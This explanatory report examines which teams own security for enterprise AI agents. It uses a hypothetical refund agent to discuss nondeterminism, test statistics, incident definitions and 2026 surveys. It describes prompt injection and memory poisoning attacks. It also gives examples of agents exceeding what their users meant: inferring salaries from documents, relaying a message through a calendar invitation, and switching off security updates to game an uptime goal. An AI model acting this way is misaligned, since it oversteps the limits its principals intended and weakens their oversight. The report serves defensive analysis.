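# Who Is Responsible for the Security of Enterprise AI Agents

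## The teams involved and how software security was divided before agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An enterprise LLM application sends text to an LLM and uses the reply to serve users or run a business process, such as answering staff questions about the travel policy or summarising supplier contracts. An agent is an LLM application that chooses its own steps and carries them out through other software, so it can send an email as well as draft one. LLM applications are usually non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. Securing them means preventing outsiders from misusing them and preventing the applications themselves from doing damage with the access they have. Several groups inside and outside a company share this work, and there is no settled rule about which of them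 should be responsible for the result.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the term "agent" has no rigorous definition yet, but that agents have in common that they "can determine what actions to take and then take them". ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom similarly distinguish agentic AI from generative AI in joint guidance. Generative AI makes content for a person to use or act on, whereas agentic AI connects a model to other software and acts without waiting for a person. People still design the system, set its goals, choose the conditions that trigger it and decide what information reaches it.

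### The four parts of an agent

Anthropic's letter to NIST separates four parts that together determine what an agent can do. The model interprets text and picks the next step. The tools are the services or functions the agent can call, such as email, a database or a payment system, and they set the limits of what it can reach. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the instructions, passes on tool calls, carries context from one step to the next and keeps the loop running until the task is done. Every action goes through the harness, so it is the natural place to record a run. The environment is the computer, network and accounts within which the agent runs. Limits on files, network connections and credentials belong in the environment, where they apply regardless of what the model attempts.

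Anthropic argues that most security evaluation looks at the model, while the harness and the environment determine how much damage follows when the model fails. A successful prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in what the model reads, so that the model follows it as an instruction) does little damage in a closed-off environment with a few narrow tools, but it can do much more if the model has access to stored passwords. This argument is convenient for a company that sells models, since it moves attention to what customers build around them, but it is hard to dispute. For example, a payment tool that rejects any sum above a fixed limit will do so no matter what the model has read.

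### The refund agent and the people around it

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to 200 dollars. The agent handles 5,000 tickets a day, so it could pay out up to a million dollars daily, and customer data is also at risk. The retailer rents the model from an AI company and runs the agent on an internal agent platform, which provides the harness and the environment.

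The 200-dollar limit could go in more than one of the four parts, through small engineering choices made by different people. A line in the agent's instructions telling the model to stay under 200 dollars works as long as the model follows it, while a check inside the payment tool works whatever the model does. The retailer could also restrict the tool to paying only the card that bought the goods. Anthropic makes a similar point, that a company can let an agent pay without letting it choose anyone at all as the payee.

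The head of customer service is the business manager who wants shorter queues at a lower cost. The application team builds and runs this one agent, writes its instructions and picks its tools. The security function, the company's central security staff under the chief information security officer (CISO), writes the security rules for the whole company, watches for attacks and investigates them. The platform owner at this retailer is an internal platform team, which runs the shared system on which several departments build agents. If a company builds its agents inside a vendor's product, the platform owner is the vendor. The retailer as a whole is the deploying organisation, the company that puts the agent to use, as distinct from the AI company that supplies the model.

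The guidance from ASD's ACSC contains a scenario close to this one. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly checking its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses the standing permissions to call sensitive account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. One could blame whoever added the component, whoever granted the access or whoever left the agents poorly separated, and those could easily be three different teams.

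### Doing the work and answering for it

Much of the argument over agents depends on the distinction between "responsible" and "accountable," which people often use as synonyms. The person or team responsible for a security control carries it out. The accountable person has the authority to make decisions about it and answers for the result. For example, an engineer may be responsible for installing a patch, while the engineer's director is accountable for whether it gets installed.

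Teams usually separate the two with a RACI table. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) explains the layout in its project-management guide, *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*: tasks run down the left side, job titles run across the top, and each cell holds a letter. R marks whoever does the work, and A marks the person accountable for it. C marks people the team must consult before a decision, and I marks people it must inform afterwards. UCSF discourages assigning more than one R to a task and suggests a lower-case "r" for helpers, whereas TechTarget's *RACI matrix for project management success with example* allows several. Both guides say each task has exactly one A.

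The hardest A to assign in a RACI table is usually the one for risk acceptance. Controls never remove every risk, so someone with authority has to accept the residual risk for the company. The US government has a formal procedure for this, set out in a NIST control that CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces. Each agency must assign a senior official who authorises each system before it starts operating and explicitly accepts the risk. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) gives accountability as the purpose of this step. The official receives a security plan, assessment reports and a list of outstanding fixes, and then approves or denies authorisation. Only a federal employee may hold the role, not a contractor. The control describes these officials as "both responsible and accountable" for the risks of operating the system, although RACI tables are meant to distinguish the two. An optional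 extension lets several officials authorise a system jointly. Private companies do not have to follow this procedure, though the control notes that they may have similar processes.

Companies also need to decide which departments own risks and which ones check the owners. The common scheme is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which grew out of practice in finance. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* recounts that Britain's financial regulator observed in 2003 that many firms already had "three lines of defence", and that the IIA issued its own version in 2013. Operating teams form the first line, which owns and manages the risks of its own work. Risk and security specialists form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board on whether the arrangement works. The IIA's *Statements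 of Position* include a revision of 8 July 2026, which replaced the earlier paper and primarily addresses boards. The revision keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

In its earlier paper, the IIA listed information and technology security among the oversight roles. It held that operating teams remain responsible for managing risk even where a regulator requires oversight staff to report separately to the board. On that reading, the retailer's CISO challenges the refund agent's owners but does not become one of them. The division is less clear in practice because the model's lines are roles, not departments, so a security team that also runs the company's login system is doing operating work. Security staff are also part of management and never fully independent of it. Only audit is, and it stays independent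 by not giving assurance on anything it has recently run. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, reasonably objects that operating managers care mainly about objectives and performance targets. The IIA also counts back-office support as operating work, which puts the application team and the internal platform team in the same line. This matters for agents because the model has no rule for choosing between the two teams.

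### The older routine, step by step

Suppose the same retailer had built a refund page for its website ten years earlier. The customer enters an order number, and the page checks the date and price against fixed rules, then issues or declines the refund. The retailer would probably have secured that page with some version of the Microsoft routine described in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005).

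The work starts with requirements. The product team asks the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy", who stays with the project from planning to release. The product team also writes down its security goals, the industry standards that apply and the features customers will expect.

The design review comes next, and its main exercise is threat modelling. For each component, the team lists what the software must protect, the interfaces through which someone could reach it, the harm that could follow and how likely it is. The team then picks a countermeasure for each threat. On the refund page, the software must protect the retailer's money, and one interface is the order number box. An obvious threat is a stranger entering other people's order numbers, and requiring a login would counter it. The designers also apply least privilege, giving the program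 only the access its task needs.

While engineers write the code, scanning tools search it for known kinds of flaw, and "fuzzing" tools feed it malformed input to see whether it breaks. Microsoft now also requires a manual review by someone other than the engineer who wrote the code. In a penetration test, testers attack the software as an intruder would. Microsoft has both its own staff and outside firms run these tests on its online services.

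In Lipner and Howard's account, sign-off then comes through a Final Security Review, which a central security team independent of the developers carries out two to six months before the software is complete. The software must already be stable by then. The reviewers start with a questionnaire and an interview. They re-examine bugs that the product team first marked as security problems and later cleared, and they check the software against newly reported flaws in similar products. A major version also needs a penetration test. Lipner and Howard insist that the review should give the product team and top management a picture of the software's condition, not just a pass or fail, and that finding every remaining flaw would be infeasible.

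Teams also patch software after release. Microsoft concedes in its guidance that any software can ship with unknown security issues "despite best efforts and intentions", so the team prepares before launch. In Lipner (2010), the release step includes a response plan with engineering, management and on-call contacts, and with servicing arrangements for all the code, including third-party code. When someone reports a flaw, engineers find the fault, correct it and send out the fix.

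A RACI table for the refund page might look like this, with the letters as one plausible arrangement among several.

| Task | Head of customer service | Application team | Security function | Internal platform team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the security requirements | C | A, R | C | I |
| Review the design | I | R | A | C |
| Run the penetration test | I | C | A, R | I |
| Accept the residual risk and release | A | R | C | I |
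| Patch the page's own code | I | A, R | C | I |
| Patch the servers | I | I | C | A, R |

Lipner and Howard report that outsiders found security flaws at a significantly lower rate in software that had gone through the process than in software that hadn't. This is Microsoft's account of its own products, but the approach spread well beyond the company and is still being revised. Booth, Ogata and colleagues drafted new and improved practices for NIST in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* in December 2025.

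Cloud computing had already complicated this division by moving part of the work to another company. Suppliers responded by publishing shared responsibility models, tables that show which security duties fall to the supplier and which to the customer. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. A customer who rents a bare virtual server patches its operating system and configures its firewall. With a managed storage service, Amazon takes over the operating system, and the customer remains responsible for the data and permissions. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) warns that customers often assume the provider covers more than it does, and that cloud platforms "do what they're told" without anyone at the provider checking the instructions.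 The NSA calls both sides accountable. NIST had taken a stricter position in January 2012, when Tim Grance, a co-author of its cloud guidelines, said that accountability for security and privacy "cannot be delegated to a cloud provider". AI suppliers have since drawn up similar tables for models and agents.

### What the routine takes for granted

The routine rests on three assumptions about software that hold less well for an agent that varies its output and chooses its own actions. Each assumption also helps explain why several teams could share the work without much friction.

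One property of conventional software is that the same input gives the same output. If the refund page declines a 90-day-old order in the test, it will decline that order in production until someone changes the code or its settings. This is why Lipner and Howard want a stable product before the final review. It also lets a security team examine the software, report its findings and move on to the next project, leaving the application team to run the version they reviewed.

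The routine also assumes that a program's permissions describe what it will do. The refund page may have permission to write to the payment system, but its code uses that permission in one place, for one purpose, after one set of checks. A reviewer who knows little about customer service can read the list of permissions alongside the design and judge the danger fairly well. The review can happen once, at deployment, because the page will not start using its access in new ways later.

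The last assumption is that engineers can locate a fault and fix it. Say the page pays out twice when a customer presses the button twice. An engineer reproduces the error, traces it to a few lines of code, corrects them and repeats the test to confirm that the error is gone. The location of the fault also determines who repairs it. The application team fixes faults in the page's code, and the platform team fixes faults in the server software.

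## Why variable outputs and independent action leave tasks without an owner

The refund agent satisfies none of these three assumptions. It can answer the same email differently on different days. Its permissions limit what it can do but don't predict what it will do. When it does something wrong, there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

### Where the variation comes from

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token it knows, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

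P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the refund agent chooses between "approve" and "decline" with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 69% and 31%. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, which in theory removes chance.

Not every supplier offers that setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users choose the temperature. The researchers ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements, and its success rate was close to 96% each time, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid test cases changed from run to run. Each customer sees only one case, and a steady average can hide a lot of variation between runs of that case.

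Even a temperature of zero leaves some variation, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The paper shows that the variation comes mainly from the number of other requests the server is handling, not from the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel cores finish, as people often assume. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same result, but servers process requests in batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The retailer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the model provider's servers are.

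To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar fix for SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers. With the fix, SGLang produced a single output across 50 trials in every test, compared with as many as 18 in its normal mode.

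A newer paper, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature zero for one small OpenAI model and 9% for a small Llama model. Both models are now old. Much of the variation was rewording, since the outputs shared most of their vocabulary, and a reworded apology does not harm the retailer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) better indicates where harm might occur. It found that numerical differences hardly affect tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If refund decisions behave like tokens, which the paper did not test, clear cases will get the same decision every time, but borderline ones may not.

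The model can also change without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and compared the probabilities it returned. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of which were among the 19 they tracked at OpenAI. Of these changes, 34 involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to be more stable. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers said they could not share details, and two others did not reply. A retailer in the same position could not be sure that its test results still applied to the system it was using.

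The last source of variation is the context, which is everything the model reads besides its fixed instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six-agency guidance with the support-ticket scenario, warns that agents may act differently on identical prompts because their context or surroundings differ. For the refund agent, the context includes the order history, earlier messages and whatever the tools return. In the 2026 drift measurements, slight changes to the input raised the share of distinct outputs at temperature zero from 24% to 57% for the OpenAI model, and from 9% to 27% for the Llama model.

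The retailer could remove the other sources of variation by running an open model on its own servers in deterministic mode. Its engineers could then replay a bad ticket exactly, which would help an investigation. They still couldn't predict how the agent would handle tomorrow's emails, because customers write different emails each time.

### What a clean test proves

One test was enough for each rule on the refund page, but testing the agent is closer to sampling. Suppose the application team runs 300 test tickets and the agent handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For 300 tickets, the bound is about 1%.

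For 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. At 5,000 tickets a day, the team has therefore shown only that the agent probably gets no more than about 50 tickets a day wrong. If the agent wrongly refunded 200 dollars on each of 50 tickets a day, the retailer would lose 10,000 dollars a day even though the agent had passed every test.

Now suppose the agent is better than that and fails once in 1,000 tickets. The chance of at least one failure in n tickets is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 99.3% for p = 0.001 and a day's 5,000 tickets. The retailer should expect about five failures a day, yet a 300-run test of the same agent would show no failures about 74% of the time. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the team would need about 15,000 runs without a failure, equal to three days of real traffic. Strictly speaking, it would have to repeat those runs after each change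 to the model.

The choice of test tickets matters as much as their number, since running one ticket 300 times shows little about how the agent handles others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the average success rate from the share of tasks that succeed on every repeated run. Two agents could both average 90%. One always fails one type of ticket in ten and never fails the rest, so 90% of its ticket types succeed every time. The other fails one time in ten on every type, so only about 59% of its ticket types would succeed five times in a row. The retailer could send the first agent's bad type to human staff, but it has no such remedy when failures are spread across every type.

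*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs for the same reason, with extra runs where mistakes would do more harm. It keeps the results separate instead of combining them into one score, so that a high completion rate cannot hide frequent rule-breaking. It also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. This is sensible because a team that has already seen its results will be tempted to call them acceptable. But somebody has to choose those minimums, which is as much a business decision as a technical one.

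### Why the figures do not hold against an attacker

The arithmetic assumes that the test tickets resemble real ones and that each run is independent of the others. Neither assumption holds when someone is trying to steal refunds. Attackers write their own emails, so the failure rate on ordinary tickets hardly applies to them. They also learn from refusals, which carry no penalty and may show them which sentence to change. Once a wording works, they can send it again from a hundred accounts the same afternoon.

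If a defence fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker has an even chance of getting past it within about 700 attempts, even without learning anything from the failures. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) writes that defenders are uncertain about the whole system, while an attacker has to work out only one path through it. Dykstra argues that an agent makes this worse because anyone who can influence what it reads can steer how it interprets its task. An outsider who wants to manipulate a human colleague has to deceive them, and companies already train their staff to expect that.

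Better engineering can lower the success rate of prompt injection, but nobody has found a complete fix. With a database, a programmer can send the command and the customer's data separately, so the database will not run the data as a command. An LLM receives the retailer's instructions, the order record and the customer's email as one stream of text. Training can make the model tend to give some parts of that stream more weight, but can't guarantee that it always will. Anthropic told NIST that an agent "has no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from injected instructions". Anthropic's defence combines training, classifiers that look for attacks in the text and in the model's internal activity, and requests for the user's permission. The company concedes that no model will ever be perfectly robust.

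Customer support agents are especially hard to secure because they should do some of what strangers ask. "Your manager has already approved this refund" may be an attack, but it looks much like a legitimate request such as "Please refund my order." A filter that catches one version of an attack will miss others, so blocking a particular wording does not fix the vulnerability as a software patch would.

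Some agents also save notes for later use. An attacker can plant a false statement in a document, the agent may store it as a fact, and the harm may come weeks after any scan of the document. One successful attack could then affect many tickets, so the failures would no longer be independent, even if the attacker did nothing more.

### Harm without an attacker or a fault

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic argued in its March 2026 letter to NIST that existing guidance covers outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse a system, but not a working agent that causes harm within its permissions. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete the past month's emails "and all emails from a specific person". The user means that person's emails from the past month, but the agent deletes everything from the past month and everything that person ever sent.

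In another example, an agent has no access to the human resources system but works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters that someone left in shared storage. A third agent cannot send email, so it passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In all these cases, the agent pursues the user's goal in a way the user never meant to allow. Anthropic argues that the ability to find such workarounds also makes agents useful, so an engineer cannot simply remove it.

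Some of these problems are older than Anthropic suggests. The email instruction is ambiguous, and a new human assistant might have read it the same way. Leaving offer letters in shared storage is an ordinary permissions mistake that a curious employee could have exploited. But the employee would have needed a motive and an afternoon to do it, and would probably have known that the result was off limits. An agent can do the same thing incidentally while preparing a budget summary.

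The six agencies describe a related problem, specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the goal's purpose. Their example is an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The refund agent could do something similar if the application team rewards it for closing tickets quickly and keeping customers happy, because paying the refund will often be the best way to do both.

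### Whether such harm counts as an incident

The security team normally runs a company's procedures for security incidents, so the definition of an incident affects who has to act. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses a definition from a 2014 US statute. That definition covers any occurrence that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system.

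Anthropic argues that its examples may fall outside these words. The agent arguably had authority, because it used calendar access that the user had given it. In the salary case, the agent had permission to read every document, so there was no breach of confidentiality in the technical sense. Anthropic correctly adds that all seven of the guide's sample incidents involve an attacker.

However, Anthropic's letter discusses only half of the definition. The other half covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". It applies whether or not the actor had authority, and it does not require an attacker. If the company has a security policy against deriving salaries from other records, the agent's inference violates that policy and counts as an incident, regardless of what the agent had permission to read.

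Other definitions in NIST publications are broader still. According to NIST's online glossary, the previous edition of the same guide relied on policy violations alone. A systems-engineering publication in the glossary uses "anomalous or unexpected event", which would cover nearly everything in Anthropic's letter. The glossary's *cybersecurity incident* entry includes an older definition based on whether an event affected the organisation enough to need a response.

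The gap is therefore narrower than Anthropic's letter suggests, but it exists. An agent can break a policy only if somebody has written one, and agents find routes nobody thought to forbid. The deleted emails are hard to classify even under the full definition, because the information is no longer available, but the user had the right to delete it and asked for something very like what happened.

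A company can close much of the gap itself. Nelson and colleagues expect each organisation to define incidents in its own policy, and they advise monitoring for "deviations from expected activity" as well as unauthorised activity. Monitoring for deviations works only if somebody has decided what activity to expect from the agent.

Suppose 400 customers return goods too late, and their moving emails about illness and delayed trains persuade the refund agent to pay them 150 dollars each. The retailer loses 60,000 dollars, even though there was no attacker, the credentials were valid and every payment was below the limit. The agent broke the returns policy, not a security policy. The security team could reasonably regard this as a customer-service problem, and the application team could point out that the software has no bug.

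### Why single actions are the wrong thing to check

A control that examines one payment at a time would flag none of those 400 payments. In the salary example, reading a budget and reading a letter in a shared folder are each harmless, but combining them causes harm. Likewise, two refunds of 150 dollars on one order both pass a check for sums above 200. Looking up addresses and replying to customers are both part of the agent's job, but looking up one customer's address and sending it to another is a privacy breach.

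*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls agent security "a path property". In the paper's terms, an agent is capable if at least one route leads to the goal, but reliable only if every step it took was permissible. The paper's example is an internal audit agent that reads invoices, queries the accounting system, records exceptions and consults a specialist agent. Whether it may take a given step depends on who started the run, what it has already read, how much of its budget remains and whether a person has approved.

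Their software therefore checks the rules again before every action and passes restrictions along when one agent calls another. In their own evaluation, it intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a rule, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. Somebody would still have to decide whether missing about one violation in twenty was acceptable and whether the protection justified the unfinished tasks.

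No one can realistically review every sequence of tool calls an agent might make in advance. An agent with ten tools that takes six steps has a million possible sequences, even before counting the different inputs it could give each tool. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent takes similar steps on repeated runs separately from whether it succeeds, and notes that varying sequences make compliance audits harder. An auditor who has approved one successful run cannot assume that the next successful run took the same steps.

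Judging a sequence of actions also takes more knowledge of the business than judging a permission. Anyone can see that 150 is below a limit of 200, but it takes someone from customer service to know that a refund, a voucher and a free replacement are too much for one broken kettle.

### Three tasks that nobody holds

When a person approves a change, colleagues can question them afterwards and the company can penalize them. Dykstra observes that when an agent approves a change, no one is responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to someone. The older division of work leaves at least three such responsibilities unassigned.

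Someone has to accept a failure rate for the agent. The refund page's RACI table made the head of customer service accountable for accepting the residual risk, but that was a single decision about a finished product whose remaining flaws might never surface. With the agent, the retailer can expect a certain number of wrong refunds every day it runs. Someone must choose the tolerable number before testing starts, pay for the thousands of test runs needed to support it, and review it whenever the model or the tools change. The head of customer service can weigh 50 bad refunds against a shorter queue, but may not realise that 300 clean tests do not rule out 50. The application team knows the statistics but has an interest in a generous target. Neither can estimate how far the number would rise under attack, which is closer to the security function's work.

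Limits on what the agent can do also need an owner. The refund page's code set most of its limits automatically, but an agent can use any permission it holds, in any order. Someone has to decide how much it may pay out in a day or on one order, which records it may combine, and whether it may write to anyone except the customer who opened the ticket. Each limit makes the agent a little less useful, and different teams control the means of enforcing them. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out an agent that handles money and customer records, and someone would have to tell the head of customer service not to use one.

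The hardest task to assign is stopping and repairing the agent when nothing has malfunctioned. In the older routine, the security team handles attacks, the application team handles bugs and the platform team handles server failures. The 400 late returns trigger none of these responses. Nelson and colleagues advise companies to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down technology, but that authority is part of a policy for incidents, and perhaps nobody has declared an incident here. Someone must notice a pattern in payments that look fine individually, decide that it justifies halting a system that clears 5,000 tickets a day, and have the access to halt it on a Sunday.

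Repair is just as unclear. The application team could reword the instructions, remove a tool or tighten a limit. The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that operators can go back to one they know behaves well. Going back will not recover the money, and the retailer cannot restore an earlier model if its supplier has replaced it without notice.

Rerunning the 400 tickets after a change will show only that those tickets now come out right, and the new instruction may have made others worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* checks for this with a paired statistical test that compares which tasks succeed on every run before and after a change. If 30 types of ticket have become reliable and five no longer are, someone still has to decide whether to switch the agent back on.

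## Who holds the job in companies today

Polls from 2026 show which executives answer for AI and how many companies have not chosen one. They don't show who would halt the refund agent on a Sunday, because pollsters mostly asked about AI as a whole.

The most detailed figures come from an October report by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and the executive search firm Artico Search. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, writes that 514 CISOs answered the report's questions on AI, and that the executive they named as primarily accountable for AI governance varied with company size.

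| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Executive most often accountable | Companies where the CISO is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion dollars | 249 | CISO, 26% | 26% |
| 1 to 10 billion dollars | 192 | Chief information officer (CIO), 38% | 11% |
| 10 billion dollars or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% | 7% |

The steep fall in the CISO's share between the smallest companies and the largest is probably not due to chance. A small company has fewer executives to choose from, and its CISO may be the only one who has dealt with AI risks. The ranking within the largest group is much less certain. The CIO, who runs a company's IT, came second there with 18%, or about 13 people against 16 for the chief AI officer. If two people had chosen the CIO instead of the chief AI officer, the order would have reversed.

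Only CISOs took part in the survey, and Deloitte found a CISO at 49% of the organisations in its own 2026 survey. A company without a CISO cannot make one accountable, so the 26% figure is probably too high for small companies in general.

No single post is responsible in a majority of companies in any size group. Among the largest companies, the chief AI officer, the CIO and the CISO together account for only 47%. BSI, the British standards body, likewise reports that some firms have chief AI officers, some have widened the CIO's role, and others rely on councils or leave the matter to business units. It concludes that the title matters less than whether its holder has the power and resources to act.

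Hinton reports that 15% to 19% of companies, depending on size, name no executive at all, and Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, gives 14% to 19%. Surprisingly, large companies are only slightly more likely than small ones to name one. A committee may still do the work at companies with no named executive, but it is seldom a board committee. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others have fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

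### The head of AI security

In the same report, 65% of companies with revenue of $10 billion or more have a head of AI security. It is a dedicated job at 18% of these companies, and at 47% someone combines it with another leadership role. Nick Kakolowski, IANS's research director, told Hinton that respondents mentioned the position more often than any other new role.

Press accounts differ on how common the post is elsewhere. Coker reports that it exists at 9% of companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion and at 6% of companies with less. Hinton also reports 6% for the smallest companies, but counts only dedicated posts in that figure and says another 38% combine the role with other work. Coker's figures therefore seem to leave out combined posts, and about 44% of the smallest companies may have someone with this responsibility.

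The holder of a combined post might be a senior specialist with a team, or a manager with an added duty. The percentages don't show which, or whether the holder has the authority to refuse a release or switch off an agent. Artico Search also recruits security executives, so it benefits when companies decide they need a new one.

### Governance and security are different jobs

AI governance means deciding which uses of AI a company allows and on what terms, including fairness, privacy and legal compliance. AI security is the narrower job of preventing misuse and damage. Governance covers whether the refund agent may turn down a sick customer without a person looking at the case, while security covers whether a stranger can trick it into refunding someone else's order. A retailer could make its CIO accountable for governance and its CISO for security, so the low figures for CISOs in the IANS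 report do not mean that CISOs have little to do with agents.

A Google-commissioned survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit industry body, found that security teams lead on protecting AI in 53% of organisations. Decisions about deploying AI are spread more widely, across dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups, according to Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*. The people who launch an agent are therefore often not responsible for protecting it.

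A survey by Acuvity, an AI security company, conflicts with that figure. Security Magazine reports that CIOs led AI security at 29% of the enterprises surveyed, followed by chief data officers at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15% and CISOs at 14.5%. The categories may explain part of the difference, since a security team that reports to the CIO could be counted under either the CIO or the CISO. But that hardly explains a gap this wide, and neither figure deserves much weight alone.

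The wording of the question makes an even bigger difference. In Splunk's *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era*, 96% of CISOs are responsible for AI governance and risk management, compared with the 7% to 26% who are primarily accountable for governance in the IANS report. Splunk, which sells monitoring software and belongs to Cisco, took its figure from a survey of 650 CISOs, which Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) dates to July and August 2025. The two results are compatible if CISOs distinguish responsible from accountable as a RACI table does. A CISO who vets models and helps write the policy would then be responsible for governance even though somebody else is accountable for it.

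Survey answers differ when the question is about blame. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or serious error in their organisation. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the CIO or chief technology officer (18%) and the CISO (13%), while 20% did not know. Aikido, which sells tools for securing code, asked whom the organisation would ultimately hold accountable if a flaw in AI-written code caused an incident, and 53% chose the security team. However, respondents could choose several answers, and the question was about faulty code, which is a more familiar problem than an agent paying the wrong customer.

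### The controls companies use

Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, two security specialists, asked their peers about securing AI. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet established who was accountable, so a quarter had no single owner.

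Zeltser's *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* invited anyone whose job included securing AI to take an anonymous ten-question survey and pass it on, and over 300 people responded. Organisations where nobody has that job would rarely appear in such a sample, so the true share of organisations without an owner for AI security is probably higher than the survey found.

Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features from AI and cloud providers came second, controls built in-house third, and specialised AI security products last. The ranking surprised Zeltser, who promotes a catalogue of such specialised products. Starting with existing tools makes sense, but some parts of an agent have no close equivalent in older software.

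The parts least likely to have a dedicated control were the orchestration layer (roughly, the harness), the data flowing through a run, and the credentials the agent uses. Respondents most often named the data and the credentials as their greatest worry. At the retailer, an existing monitoring tool might record that the agent opened an order and paid 150 dollars, but probably not which sentence in the customer's email led it to pay.

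Written AI policies are more common than tests of AI systems. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports on a separate survey of 113 CISOs, in which 66% had a dedicated AI policy and 71% had not tested their AI systems. Without tests, a company cannot put an upper bound on an agent's failure rate.

### Agents acting without approval

Companies have meanwhile given agents more freedom. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. A company that had dropped approval for just one trivial step could say yes, so the figure shows the direction of change better than its extent. ISACA's poll gives a better idea of the extent. Only 36% of its respondents said people approve most AI actions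 beforehand, 26% said people review a selection afterwards, and 20% did not know how oversight worked.

Approval matters less if somebody can reconstruct what the agent did. In the survey Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI reaches data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The true share may be lower, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. If the refund agent used an employee's login, the 400 late refunds might be recorded as that employee's work.

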